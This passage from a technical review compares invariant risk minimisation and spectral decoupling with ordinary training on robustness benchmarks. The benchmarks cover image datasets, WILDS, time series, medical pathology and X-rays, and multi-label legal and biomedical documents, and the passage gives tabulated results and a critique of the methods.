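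On Biased MNIST, IRMv1's accuracy fell similarly, from 38.3% to 21.8%, as Shrestha and colleagues increased the number of labelled cues from one to seven. Each added cue multiplies the number of possible groups by ten, so with seven cues each digit has ten million possible groups, and most of those that occur contain a single image. Group DRO, which like IRMv1 samples by group, fell from 25.2% to 16.6%. Group upweighting, which changes the weights in the loss but not the sampling, rose from 21.5% to 44.0%. This suggests that sampling by group causes part of the decline. Running IRMv1 with the same sampling but no penalty would confirm or rule this out, but the study doesn't include that run.

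### Spectral decoupling in later tests

*OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) tested SD again, this time on three image datasets with a larger network (ResNet-18) and five runs per method. The first dataset is Biased MNIST, made harder with six cues that each agree with the digit in 95% of training images. The second, COCO-on-Places, has nine kinds of object pasted onto backgrounds. The third, BAR, has photographs of six actions, and the settings differ between training and test, such as climbing on rock in training and on snow in the test.

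| Dataset | ERM | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST, harder version | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| COCO-on-Places, familiar backgrounds with no link to the object | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| BAR | 51.3% | 51.3% |

SD changed none of these averages by more than the variation between runs. On Biased MNIST, its minority accuracy was between 0 and 0.7 points higher than ERM's, depending on the cue. For digit size, the cue with the largest effect, SD raised minority accuracy from 31.3% to 32.0% and lowered majority accuracy from 87.2% to 83.4%.

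Average accuracy on BAR is equal for SD and ERM, but accuracy on individual classes differs. SD raised accuracy on diving from 29.2% to 35.8% and lowered it on throwing from 31.8% to 18.5%. Both changes are large compared with the variation between runs for those classes. Fishing rose by 11.3 points, but ERM's accuracy on it had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so that gain is much less certain. Repeated runs of the same method tended to favour different classes, which the paper tentatively attributes to the random order of training batches.

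*OccamNets* mainly studies a different remedy, a network that can stop after an early layer when an image is easy. A penalty encourages the network to base its answer on a small part of the image. On Biased MNIST, an OccamNet scored 65.0% without labels for the cues. Adding SD reduced that to 55.2%, and accuracy fell more on minority images than on majority images. For digit colour, minority accuracy fell from 61.5% to 50.9% and majority accuracy from 96.3% to 92.9%. On COCO-on-Places, adding SD lowered the OccamNet's accuracy from 43.4% to 39.4%. It is unclear why the two methods conflict, but SD's limit on confidence may interfere with the OccamNet's own penalty, which already pushes parts of the image towards uncertain predictions.

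### Invariance and long-tailed classes

Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, tested an IRM-style method, IFL, on ImageNet-GLT. This dataset has 1,000 classes with between 4 and 570 training images each. It has no predefined environments, so IFL constructs them. After 60 rounds of ordinary training, IFL treats the network's confidence in the correct class as a sign of how typical an image is. It then builds a second environment in which the 20% of each class with the lowest confidence make up 80% of the examples. IFL replaces the IRMv1 gradient penalty with a penalty on the distance between an image's features and the centre of its class, which is the same in both environments.

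On a test set with equally sized classes, IFL raised accuracy from 59.3% to 62.7% on classes with more than 100 training images, and from 14.4% to 18.9% on classes with fewer than 20. Precision, the share of predictions that were correct, also rose for both groups. On CelebA, by contrast, SD gained on one class and lost on the other.

For rare classes alone, simple rebalancing helped much more. Logit adjustment, which shifts each class's score according to the class's frequency, reached 31.5% accuracy on rare classes, 17.1 points above ERM, but lowered accuracy on common classes by 4.8 points. Adding IFL to logit adjustment then raised accuracy by 5.4 points on rare classes and 2.4 on common ones. Adding IFL to LWS, a method that rescales the classifier after training, raised accuracy on common classes by about 6 points but lowered it on rare classes by about as much.

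Tang and colleagues designed IFL to make the network ignore features that vary within a class, such as background. To test this, they trained on classes of equal size and divided the images of each class into six clusters by appearance. IFL gained 4.4 points on images from the most common clusters and 3.4 points on those from the rarest, so the gap between the two groups grew slightly, from 28.8 to 29.9 points. IFL seems to have learned better features in general, without becoming less dependent on whether an image looks typical of its class.

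The original IRM loss helped less, raising overall accuracy from 42.5% to 43.7% with long-tailed training classes and from 41.7% to 44.5% with classes of equal size. Two of its five runs failed because the loss became undefined. Tang and colleagues don't break down the IRM results by class frequency, so it is unclear whether rare classes shared in the gain.

Yang, Wang and Katabi (2022), in *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond*, do provide that division. Their datasets come from several domains, such as photographs and sketches, which served as IRM's environments. They counted training images for each combination of class and domain, and tested on equal numbers from every combination. Each method had 20 random trials for tuning, followed by three final runs. Four of the five datasets contain combinations with fewer than 20 training images:

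| Dataset | Classes | ERM, over 100 images | IRM, over 100 images | ERM, under 20 images | IRM, under 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 97.1% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.7% |
| TerraIncognita | 10 | 85.6% | 83.5% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| OfficeHome | 65 | 87.8% | 87.6% | 63.1% | 61.1% |
| DomainNet | 345 | 66.0% | 64.7% | 35.9% | 33.5% |

IRM did worse than ERM on the rare combinations in all four datasets, by 2.0 to 7.8 points. It also did worse on the common ones, but by at most 2.1 points. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs, retraining the classifier with the classes balanced raised accuracy on the rare combinations to 83.9%, 17.8 points above ERM, and on the common ones by 4.1 points.

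One likely reason for IRM's losses is that class frequencies differ between domains. Suppose horses make up 5% of the animals in photographs and 30% of those in cartoons, and a certain shape is four times as likely in a horse as in another animal. An animal with that shape then has a 17% chance of being a horse in a photograph and a 63% chance in a cartoon. Shape is the core feature, but the invariance penalty discourages its use too, because its relation to the label changes with the frequency of horses. Yang, Wang and Katabi found that ERM also has trouble with such data. When class frequencies differed between two domains in a digit task, the network learned to separate the domains, and its features for the same digit no longer matched across them.

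Work on shortcuts in long-tailed data has since turned to pretrained models. In the 2026 study by Wan and colleagues, one method trained from scratch scored 65.8% on the head classes of ImageNet-LT and 36.3% on the tail. A method that fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, scored 79.7% and 72.8%. The gap between head and tail was about 7 points with pretraining and 30 without. Wan and colleagues then added their own remedy, which trains the network to base its predictions for rare classes on the image regions it uses for similar frequent ones. This gained another 2.4 points on the tail and 0.7 on the head. None of the tests of IRM and SD above started from a model like CLIP, so they don't show whether either method would improve such a model.

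## Do the gains appear when data come from naturally different sources?

Experimenters built most of the environments described so far, for example by colouring digits or by sorting questions into head and tail. The IRM paper aimed at data from naturally different sources, such as several hospitals, countries or years. In large comparisons on such data, IRM has mostly matched ERM or done worse. SD has done better than IRM, gaining one to three points over ERM on some datasets and losing about as much on others.

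### DomainBed and its three selection rules

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed that runs many training methods under the same conditions. Both researchers had worked on the original IRM paper, so they had no obvious reason to handicap IRM. The first release covered seven image datasets and nine methods, including ERM and IRM but not SD. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, are artificial. The environments in Rotated MNIST are digits turned by different angles. In the other five datasets, an environment is a style or source of picture (PACS, OfficeHome, DomainNet), an existing photo collection (VLCS) or a camera location (TerraIncognita). Each environment was used in turn as the test set, with the model trained on the rest. The paper measures out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on test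 data whose distribution differs from that of the training data.

Someone has to choose settings such as the penalty weight λ before the test, and it is not obvious which data to use for that when the test environment is unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete. They compared three rules ("domain" is their word for environment):

- Training-domain validation sets aside part of every training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled remainder. It assumes that the test data will resemble the training data.
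- Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training environment in turn, picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out ones, and retrains on all of them. It assumes that training and test environments are draws from the same wider population.
- Oracle validation picks the model by its accuracy on data from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark. They limited it to 20 looks per method and did not allow early stopping.

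The researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the whole search three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table lists ERM's accuracy first and IRM's second.

| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.4% / 78.1% | 76.8% / 77.2% | 77.8% / 77.1% |
| PACS | 85.7% / 84.4% | 83.3% / 82.9% | 87.1% / 84.6% |
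| OfficeHome | 67.5% / 66.6% | 67.3% / 66.7% | 67.1% / 67.2% |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2% / 47.9% | 46.2% / 44.0% | 52.7% / 50.9% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% / 35.7% | 40.8% / 35.3% | 41.6% / 36.0% |
| Average of these five | 63.8% / 62.5% | 62.9% / 61.2% | 65.3% / 63.2% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% / 97.9% | 98.0% / 97.7% | 98.1% / 97.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% / 51.8% | 34.2% / 36.3% | 58.5% / 70.2% |

On the five datasets of real images, IRM averaged 1.3 to 2.1 points below ERM, depending on the model-selection rule. With training-domain validation, nearly all of that deficit comes from DomainNet. On the other four datasets, IRM scored higher than ERM on two and lower on two, with differences of at most 1.3 points.

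Averaged over all seven datasets, IRM scored 0.3 points higher than ERM under oracle validation. The lead came entirely from Colored MNIST, where IRM gained 11.7 points. That gain was concentrated in the environment where colour reverses, with IRM scoring 65.2% and ERM 30.0%. When settings were chosen using only training environments, both scored about 10% in that environment.

The ERM baseline was also unusually strong. It reached 85.7% on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best published result at the time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, more random alteration of the training images and careful tuning. Some earlier gains were therefore measured against a weak baseline. The result does not refute the earlier work, because, as they note, rival methods might benefit from the same changes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz later extended the comparison to fourteen methods, and none beat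 ERM by more than one point on average.

### Spectral decoupling on the same datasets

In *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reran ERM, IRM and SD on the five datasets of real pictures. They used a smaller network (ResNet-18), DomainBed's default settings and 60 trials per method for each test environment, and held out a fifth of the data for validation.

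| Dataset | ERM | IRM | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 79.8% | 80.9% | 81.9% |
| VLCS | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| OfficeHome | 60.6% | 58.0% | 62.9% |
| TerraIncognita | 38.8% | 38.4% | 42.0% |
| DomainNet | 35.3% | 30.4% | 36.3% |
| Average | 58.1% | 56.6% | 59.7% |

This is good evidence for SD. It gained on four datasets, and its loss on VLCS is within the variation between runs. The researchers tested SD as a competitor to their own method and gave every method the same number of trials. Only their method did better on average, at 60.3%.

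But the gain is small compared with the effect of other changes. With ResNet-50 in the original DomainBed study, plain ERM averaged 63.8% on the same datasets. The gain also varies by environment. *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2024) lists PACS results for each environment, and its averages match those of Chen and colleagues, so the results are probably from the same runs. SD raised accuracy on art paintings from 78.0% to 83.2% and on photographs, cartoons and sketches by 0.5 to 1.5 points. IRM lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on art paintings and raised it by 3.8 on sketches. None of these figures shows which classes gained.

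SD probably does not work here by making the network ignore the environment. Chen and colleagues also tested a related penalty that pulls each image's logits towards the average for its class. This raised accuracy on PACS by 1.7 points, but the images still clustered by environment in a plot of what the network had learned, much as they did under ERM.

A gain of this size could disappear against a better-trained ERM baseline. *ERM++* (2023) improves ordinary ERM training, for instance by using validation data to set the length of training and then retraining on all the data. It beat two specialised methods, MIRO and DiWA, by about 1% across the five datasets, with half of MIRO's training compute and a twentieth of DiWA's. It is unclear whether adding SD to ERM++ would improve results further.

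IRM still showed no consistent gain by late 2026. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports no consistent improvement from IRM on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, while its own method, SaCRL, had the best average on all three. That comparison is less convincing because the baselines were weak. IRM averaged only 62.2% on PACS, compared with 80.9% in the runs by Chen and colleagues. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested on photographs, ERM scored 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and SaCRL 95.0%. They attribute the tie to photographs resembling the network's pretraining data, and say that SaCRL's advantage lies in the other styles.

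### Hospitals, cameras and countries

Classifying cartoons after training on photographs is not a very realistic task because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark, anyone who needed to do it would label some cartoons. *WILDS* has ten datasets whose shifts resemble those found in practice, and its 2021 version reports IRM results on nine of them. The researchers chose settings using a separate validation set that was also shifted. In iWildCam, for example, the training, validation and test photographs of animals come from three separate sets of cameras.

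| Dataset | Environments | Measure | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | Hospitals | Accuracy | 70.3% | 64.2% |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | Laboratory experiments | Accuracy | 29.9% | 8.2% |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | Molecular scaffolds | Average precision | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| CivilComments | Demographic groups mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 66.3% |
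| FMoW (satellite images) | Regions and years | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3% | 30.0% |
| PovertyMap | Countries, urban or rural | Worst-case correlation | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Amazon reviews | Reviewers | 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Py150 (code completion) | Code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 67.9% | 64.3% |

IRM scored below ERM on eight of the nine datasets. The difference was within the variation between runs on Camelyon17 and PovertyMap, but much larger than that variation on iWildCam, RxRx1, OGB-MolPCBA and Py150.

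iWildCam is the most informative of these for rare classes, because its measure is macro F1. IRM cut macro F1 by half. Its average accuracy, which Chen and colleagues take from the WILDS leaderboard, fell by only a sixth, from 71.6% to 59.8%. This suggests that rare species bore more than their share of the loss, although macro F1 also falls when a model wrongly reports a rare animal. CORAL, a method that makes the average and spread of the features similar across environments, raised both scores slightly over ERM, so using the camera labels is not harmful in itself. One probable cause of IRM's failure is that the mix of species differs between cameras, the same problem as in the earlier example of horses in photographs and cartoons.

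Small differences on iWildCam may be unreliable. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found that validation performance on it correlates only weakly with test performance, and that accuracy and macro F1 each need their own tuning. The labels also contain errors. According to *Accuracy on the Line*, most of these arise because the original annotations describe whole motion-triggered recordings rather than single frames. A gap of 16 points in macro F1 is too large for either problem to explain.

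Small environments may explain some of the other losses. OGB-MolPCBA has 437,929 molecules and 120,084 scaffolds, so an environment contains fewer than four molecules on average, far too few to estimate IRM's gradient penalty. But IRM also lost 21.7 points on RxRx1, which has about 1,230 training images per experiment, so small environments cannot explain all of the losses.

IRM produced a clear gain only on CivilComments, and its penalty was not the cause. The researchers explain that their implementation of IRM also sampled comments from the minority groups more often. CORAL used the same sampling and gained almost as much, reaching 65.6%, while group DRO reached 70.0%.

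On Camelyon17, the search selected the weakest IRM penalty in its range. ERM's accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten runs. A little data from the test hospital helped much more than any of the training methods. Moving one of that hospital's ten tissue slides into the training set raised ERM's accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%.

### Time series, tables and wearables

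Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *WOODS*, compared IRM and SD side by side on data recorded over time. WOODS has seven real datasets and three artificial ones. One of the real datasets is a forecasting task, to which neither method applies without major changes. For the five real datasets with entirely new test environments, the researchers followed DomainBed's procedure of 20 random settings and three repeats. These are the accuracies with training-domain validation:

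| Dataset | Environments | ERM | IRM | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP (sleep stages) | Recording machines | 62.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| SEDFx (sleep stages) | Age groups | 67.3% | 62.7% | 69.8% |
| PCL (imagined movements) | Research groups | 64.3% | 63.9% | 64.4% |
| LSA64 (sign language) | Signers | 53.4% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| HHAR (physical activities) | Phones and watches | 84.4% | 82.9% | 85.6% |
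| Average | | 66.4% | 62.6% | 66.2% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) did worse than empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in all five comparisons. Spectral decoupling (SD) did about as well as ERM overall, gaining 2.5 points when the test subjects came from a new age group but losing 2.7 on new signers. When the researchers used test data to choose the settings, SD averaged 68.8%, slightly ahead of ERM at 68.3%, while IRM stayed behind at 63.2%.

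The task in the remaining dataset, IEMOCAP, is to identify a speaker's emotion, and each kind of emotional change during a conversation is treated as an environment. All of the environments appear in training, but some are rare. With settings chosen for average accuracy, ERM scored 57.7%, IRM 55.9% and SD 58.0%. With settings chosen for accuracy in the worst environment, ERM scored 56.3% there, IRM 58.9% and SD 56.1%. IRM's gain of 2.6 points over ERM in the worst environment is about the size of the uncertainty in ERM's score.

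IRM has no clearer advantage when the task is to predict a number from a table of measurements. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) tested ten methods on three such datasets, again with 20 random settings and three repeats, and selected models by their lowest average error on shifted validation data. Two datasets, one simulated and one real, cover a cargo ship's power use, and their test data differ from the training data in wind speed and date. The third covers air temperature in new climates and at later dates. The benchmark does not include SD, whose penalty acts on a classifier's logits.

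| Dataset | Average error, ERM | Average error, IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Ship power, simulated | 932 kW | 934 kW |
| Ship power, real | 1,576 kW | 1,782 kW |
| Air temperature | 1.741 °C | 1.737 °C |

IRM's 13% higher error on the real ship data is hard to interpret because each method's error there had a standard deviation of more than 130 kW. A variant of IRM that also limits how much information the representation carries had a slightly lower error than ERM on the real data, at 1,531 kW, but its error on the simulated data was 22% higher than ERM's.

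More recent applied papers often include IRM only as a baseline. Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing*, trained a stress detector on wristband signals from healthy volunteers and tested it on new people, including people with opioid addiction, and on new sources of stress. Across seven datasets, their method consistently beat the baselines, including IRM. This shows little about whether IRM improves on ordinary training. Researchers also tend to know their own method best and tune it hardest, so a loss for IRM in such a paper is weaker evidence against it than a loss in DomainBed or WOODS.

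### Do these benchmarks contain a cue that reverses?

A model can fail on new data because a spurious feature now predicts the wrong label, as colour does in Colored MNIST, or because the images look unfamiliar. IRM was designed for spurious features whose relation to the label changes, but most of these benchmarks seem to test unfamiliar images. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's view, Colored MNIST is the only one of DomainBed's seven datasets in which the environment affects how images map to labels. In the others, it changes the images but probably not the mapping.

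The design of some WILDS datasets supports the same conclusion. Camelyon17 has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital, so recognising a hospital by its tissue stain does not help predict the label. In RxRx1, nearly every treatment appears once in each training experiment, so the look of an experiment does not reveal the treatment. Neither dataset has a link between environment and label that could reverse in the test data. CivilComments comes closer to a classic spurious correlation, and its gain, as noted, came from the sampling.

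Accuracy below chance is a strong sign that a cue has reversed. On the three artificial datasets in WOODS, which have a planted cue that reverses, ERM scored about 10% on two-way tasks where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracies on the real datasets don't fall below chance in this way. *Accuracy on the Line* also found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data generally have higher accuracy on shifted data, whereas a dominant cue that reversed would produce the opposite pattern. This evidence is not conclusive, since a cue could reverse for a few groups without pulling the average below chance.

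Removing a cue helps less when the cue merely stops being informative than when it reverses, as the earlier comparison of the colour and shape rules showed. IRM's poor record on natural data is therefore weak evidence about how it would handle a true reversal, but much better evidence about how much it helps someone who simply has data from several sources.

The artificial WOODS datasets show what happens under reversal. One consists of signals in which a low frequency takes the place of colour in Colored MNIST and a high frequency that of shape, with the same rates of agreement with the label. The other two use sequences of coloured digits, with the colour link varying between videos in one and over time in the other. With training-domain validation, all nine methods scored about 10% on all three. With the test environment used to choose the settings, the results were as follows:

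| Dataset | ERM | IRM | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 12.1% | 58.8% | 10.0% |
| Digits, colour link varies between videos | 30.3% | 52.7% | 27.4% |
| Digits, colour link varies over time | 28.6% | 50.6% | 31.8% |

IRM gained 22 to 47 points, but on the digit sequences this only brought it to the level of guessing. Only the results on the signals suggest that IRM learned the core feature, and its 58.8% there is still well short of the 75% that this feature allows. SD gained a lot on the original Colored MNIST but did no better than ERM here, which fits the earlier calculation that a model minimising the SD loss would still follow colour.

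SD seems better suited to cues that fade. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added increasing amounts of random noise to MNIST digits. This shift is also artificial, but it gradually destroys features that the network relies on instead of reversing a correlation. They trained on clean images and images with the lowest of ten noise levels. For each method, they used shifted test data to select the three of 20 models that did best at level 4, then tested those three at higher levels.

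| Network | Noise level | ERM | IRM | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 4 | 77.8% | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| Small network | 5 | 47.7% | 57.6% | 57.7% |
| Small network | 6 | 26.5% | 38.0% | 35.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 84.0% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 6 | 54.8% | 56.6% | 76.5% |

With ResNet-50, SD's lead over ERM grew from 0.4 points at level 4 to 21.7 at level 6, although ERM's accuracy at level 6 had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. A benchmark with only level 4 would have missed this gap. IRM gained about 10 points at the higher levels with the small network and almost nothing with the large one. Heat maps of an ERM model suggested that it relied on small local details, which noise easily corrupts. SD is supposed to make a network draw on more features, which should leave it more usable ones when noise corrupts some, but Li and colleagues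 made the maps for ERM and a method called CAD, not for SD.

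## Does spectral decoupling's gain carry over to medical images?

Hospitals differ in their scanners, stains and patients, and usually nobody has labelled the cues a network might exploit. SD needs no such labels, so medical imaging is an obvious place to use it. In the main independent study, *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021), Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues trained networks to detect prostate cancer in tissue slides and COVID-19 in chest X-rays. SD raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on slides from another hospital, but there is little evidence that the gain came from dropping a spurious feature.

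The slides came from 30 patients who had their prostates removed at Helsinki University Hospital. The researchers divided the slides into 4.7 million square tiles, 10% of which contained cancer. They set aside slides from four patients for tuning and five for testing, and trained five networks with each method.

The baseline was ERM with weight decay. In the journal version, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) report turning off weight decay for the SD networks, so each comparison is between SD and weight decay. They searched for the best SD settings but describe no similar search for weight decay.

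### A planted cue

The first experiment tested whether SD could overcome a known spurious feature. Pohjonen and colleagues took 200,000 training tiles, half benign and half cancerous, and cut 16 small squares out of some of them:

| Group | Training tiles | Test tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no cutouts | 75,000 | All benign tiles |
| Benign, cutouts | 25,000 | None |
| Cancerous, no cutouts | 97,500 | None |
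| Cancerous, cutouts | 2,500 | All cancerous tiles |

In the training set, 91% of the tiles with cutouts were benign, while all the test tiles with cutouts were cancerous. The researchers also trained control networks on tiles that all had cutouts, so that the cutouts carried no information about whether a tile was cancerous.

The table below shows the average results. Accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, so the last column follows from the other two.

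| Method | Accuracy | Cancerous tiles | Benign tiles (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.2% | 52.3% | 98.1% |
| Class-specific SD | 83.7% | 71.5% | 95.9% |
| ERM, control data | 87.5% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

SD gained 19.2 points on cancerous tiles and lost about 2 on benign ones. It closed more than two-thirds of the accuracy gap between ERM and the control.

However, plain SD gave no improvement. Only class-specific SD, which has a separate target and strength for each class, produced the gain, and only after an extensive search that used the test set. Pohjonen and colleagues found that even small changes to the chosen settings significantly reduced accuracy. Their heat maps of the image regions behind the predictions did not differ significantly between SD and ERM. They present the result only as a demonstration that SD can offer some control over what a network learns.

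Plain SD failed even though the two classes were equal in size, so class imbalance cannot explain why SD needed separate targets. The separate targets may instead have made the network more likely to predict "cancer", much as they seem to have made the CelebA network more likely to predict "blond". If the targets apply to the margins, the chosen settings would bring the training margins to about 2.6 for benign tiles and 6.0 for cancerous ones. A tile halfway between the classes would then get a logit of about 1.7 in favour of cancer.

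The accuracies are consistent with this. In log-odds, SD moved the predictions towards "cancer" by 0.83 on the cancerous tiles and 0.79 on the benign ones, a nearly uniform shift. If SD had only stopped the network from using cutouts as a sign of benign tissue, the predictions would have changed mainly on tiles with cutouts. But the control networks show an equally uniform shift relative to ERM, perhaps because the benign test tiles lacked the cutouts that these networks had seen on every training tile. The test therefore can't separate the two explanations, but adding cancerous tiles without cutouts and benign tiles with them would.

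### Blur, sharpness and stain

The next experiment had no planted cue. The researchers altered the test tiles step by step to imitate differences between scanners and laboratories. They used plain SD with a strength of λ = 0.01. They chose this value using the validation patients, so these results avoid the tuning problem in the cutout experiment.

All networks in the table were trained with augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images. These included sharpening, but not blurring or changes to a single stain, either haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei, or eosin, which colours the surrounding tissue.

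| Change to the test tiles | SD minus ERM |
|---|---|
| Strongest sharpening | +4.6 points |
| Blurring over 19 × 19 pixels | +12.4 points |
| Eosin reduced by 10% | +1.2 points |
| Eosin removed | +8.5 points |
| Haematoxylin reduced | No clear difference |

SD helped most with blur, which the networks had not been trained on. Augmentation was far more effective when it included the type of change being tested, adding almost 40 points to ERM's accuracy under the strongest sharpening.

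The null result for haematoxylin suggests a limit to spectral decoupling. Fading this stain hides the nuclei, and a network can't make up for that by using more features if the other features carry little information about cancer. Pohjonen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### Other scanners and another hospital

The same plain version of SD, with the same strength, also did better than ERM on four sets of unaltered slides:

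| Test slides | SD minus ERM |
|---|---|
| Same scanner, same group of patients | +0.35 points |
| Same scanner, 60 later patients in Helsinki | +1.0 points |
| Different scanner, same group of patients | +3.6 points |
| Radboud University Medical Center | +9.5 points |

The gain was largest at Radboud, a hospital in the Netherlands with its own scanner and staining. This is the study's best evidence for SD, because neither training nor tuning used the Radboud slides. But Radboud is only one external hospital, and the first and third rows come from only five patients, regardless of the number of tiles. Training five networks measures how much results vary between training runs, but not how much they vary between patients.

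The study reports only class-balanced accuracy for these four tests, so it is unclear how much SD improved accuracy on cancerous tiles, the rarer class in training. The gain could have come from detecting more cancerous tiles, from raising fewer false alarms, or from an improvement in one class that outweighed a smaller loss in the other.

Differences in stain seem to account for much of the Radboud gain. When the researchers used software to match the colours of the Radboud images to those of the training images, ERM's accuracy rose by 7.5 points, to about 2 points below that of SD without colour matching. SD also improved with colour matching, so the two remedies can work together. Pohjonen and colleagues estimate that colour matching takes 38.5 hours per million images, compared with 0.05 seconds for computing SD's penalty.

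### Why better accuracy elsewhere is not enough

A network can lose accuracy at a new hospital without relying on a spurious feature, so the Radboud result may not mean that SD stopped the network from using one. Suppose a network recognises cancer from the shape of the glands, which is a core feature, and a paler stain at the new hospital makes their edges harder to detect. Its accuracy will fall. Training that makes the network less sensitive to the stain will restore some of that accuracy without changing which features it uses.

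A network that relies on a spurious feature can also score well at a new hospital, because the feature may be just as useful there. Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs are an example. Suppose that 80% of patients with a collapsed lung at the new hospital have a drain, and 5% of other patients do. A network that detected only drains would have an average accuracy of 87.5% over the two classes. It would beat a network that ignored drains and classified the lungs correctly 85% of the time, but it would miss every collapsed lung that had not been treated with a drain.

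Accuracy can also rise because the network keeps the spurious feature and learns others alongside it, as SD did with colour on Colored MNIST.

Researchers could get more direct evidence by changing only the suspected cue in an image and measuring how much the prediction changes. They can also compare accuracy on images with and without the cue within each class. Both tests require someone to identify the cue first, which SD's users hope to avoid.

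In a later benchmark, *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024) compared 30 methods, including ERM, IRM and SD, on three tissue-image tasks in 7,560 training runs. They held the basic network fixed and chose settings without using the test environment. Pretraining on unlabelled images and randomly varying the stain during training consistently did better than the other approaches. That ranking doesn't establish whether SD beats ERM, but it suggests that people who know stain will vary should address it directly before trying a general penalty.

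### A shortcut in chest X-rays

The COVID-19 experiment comes closer to testing a natural spurious feature. Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks on two collections of chest X-rays. The first, BIMCV±, has 9,171 images of patients with and without COVID-19 from the same group of hospitals. The second adds 114,227 PadChest images, all of patients without COVID-19 at one hospital in Valencia. In the combined data, a network could label about 93% of the images correctly just by recognising PadChest images and calling them negative.

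The researchers tested both sets of networks on a third collection, with patients from at least 51 countries. They used class-specific SD here and averaged the predictions of five networks for each method. They measured performance by AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

The printed results contradict each other. Pohjonen and colleagues conclude that SD did significantly better with both training sets, but the figures in their text are higher for ERM:

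| Training data | AUC printed for ERM | AUC printed for SD |
|---|---|---|
| BIMCV± | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| BIMCV± and PadChest | 0.747 | 0.711 |

The same contradiction appears in the 2021 preprint. Either the labels on the figures are swapped or the stated conclusion is wrong, so this experiment can't count as a gain or a loss for SD.

There is also some doubt about which data Pohjonen and colleagues used to tune class-specific SD. In their 2021 preprint, they report using test data. In the journal version, they report using test data only in the cutout experiment and validation data here. The settings and results are identical in both versions.

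Whichever figures belong to which method, adding PadChest lowered AUC by nearly the same amount for both (0.065 and 0.067), despite a more than tenfold increase in training images. If SD had prevented the network from using the source of an image as a shortcut, AUC should have fallen less with SD. The researchers conclude that SD did not prevent shortcut learning, and suspect that the shortcut was too easy. In the journal version, they add that SD's gains may come solely from robustness to changes in the images. They still recommend SD for all neural networks intended for clinical use, but one external set of prostate slides is limited evidence for such a broad recommendation.

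### Rare labels in medical and legal documents

SD has also produced large gains in labelling documents. In *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022) trained language models on older documents and tested them on newer ones. The datasets were UK-LEX (British laws), EUR-LEX (European Union laws) and BIOASQ (biomedical articles). A document can have several labels, and the model decides separately whether each one applies.

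The researchers counted the more frequent half of the labels as the head and the other half as the tail. The table gives macro F1 for the versions with 69 to 112 labels:

| Dataset and labels | ERM | ERM with balanced sampling | IRM | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-LEX, head | 55.7 | 58.4 | 62.8 | 62.2 |
| UK-LEX, tail | 17.0 | 29.8 | 56.3 | 57.2 |
| EUR-LEX, head | 61.9 | 63.9 | 64.4 | 64.0 |
| EUR-LEX, tail | 19.4 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 41.1 |
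| BIOASQ, head | 60.6 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| BIOASQ, tail | 33.6 | 40.2 | 48.2 | 43.4 |

Compared with ordinary ERM, SD gained 10 to 40 points on the tail and lost nothing on the head. But Chalkidis and Søgaard used balanced sampling for all the specialised methods, which shows the model rare labels more often, so the fairer baseline is ERM with the same sampling. Against that baseline, SD gained 27.4 points on the UK-LEX tail and 3.2 on the BIOASQ tail, but lost 4.3 on the EUR-LEX tail. IRM gained 26.5 points on the UK-LEX tail and 8.0 on the BIOASQ tail, and was level on the EUR-LEX tail.

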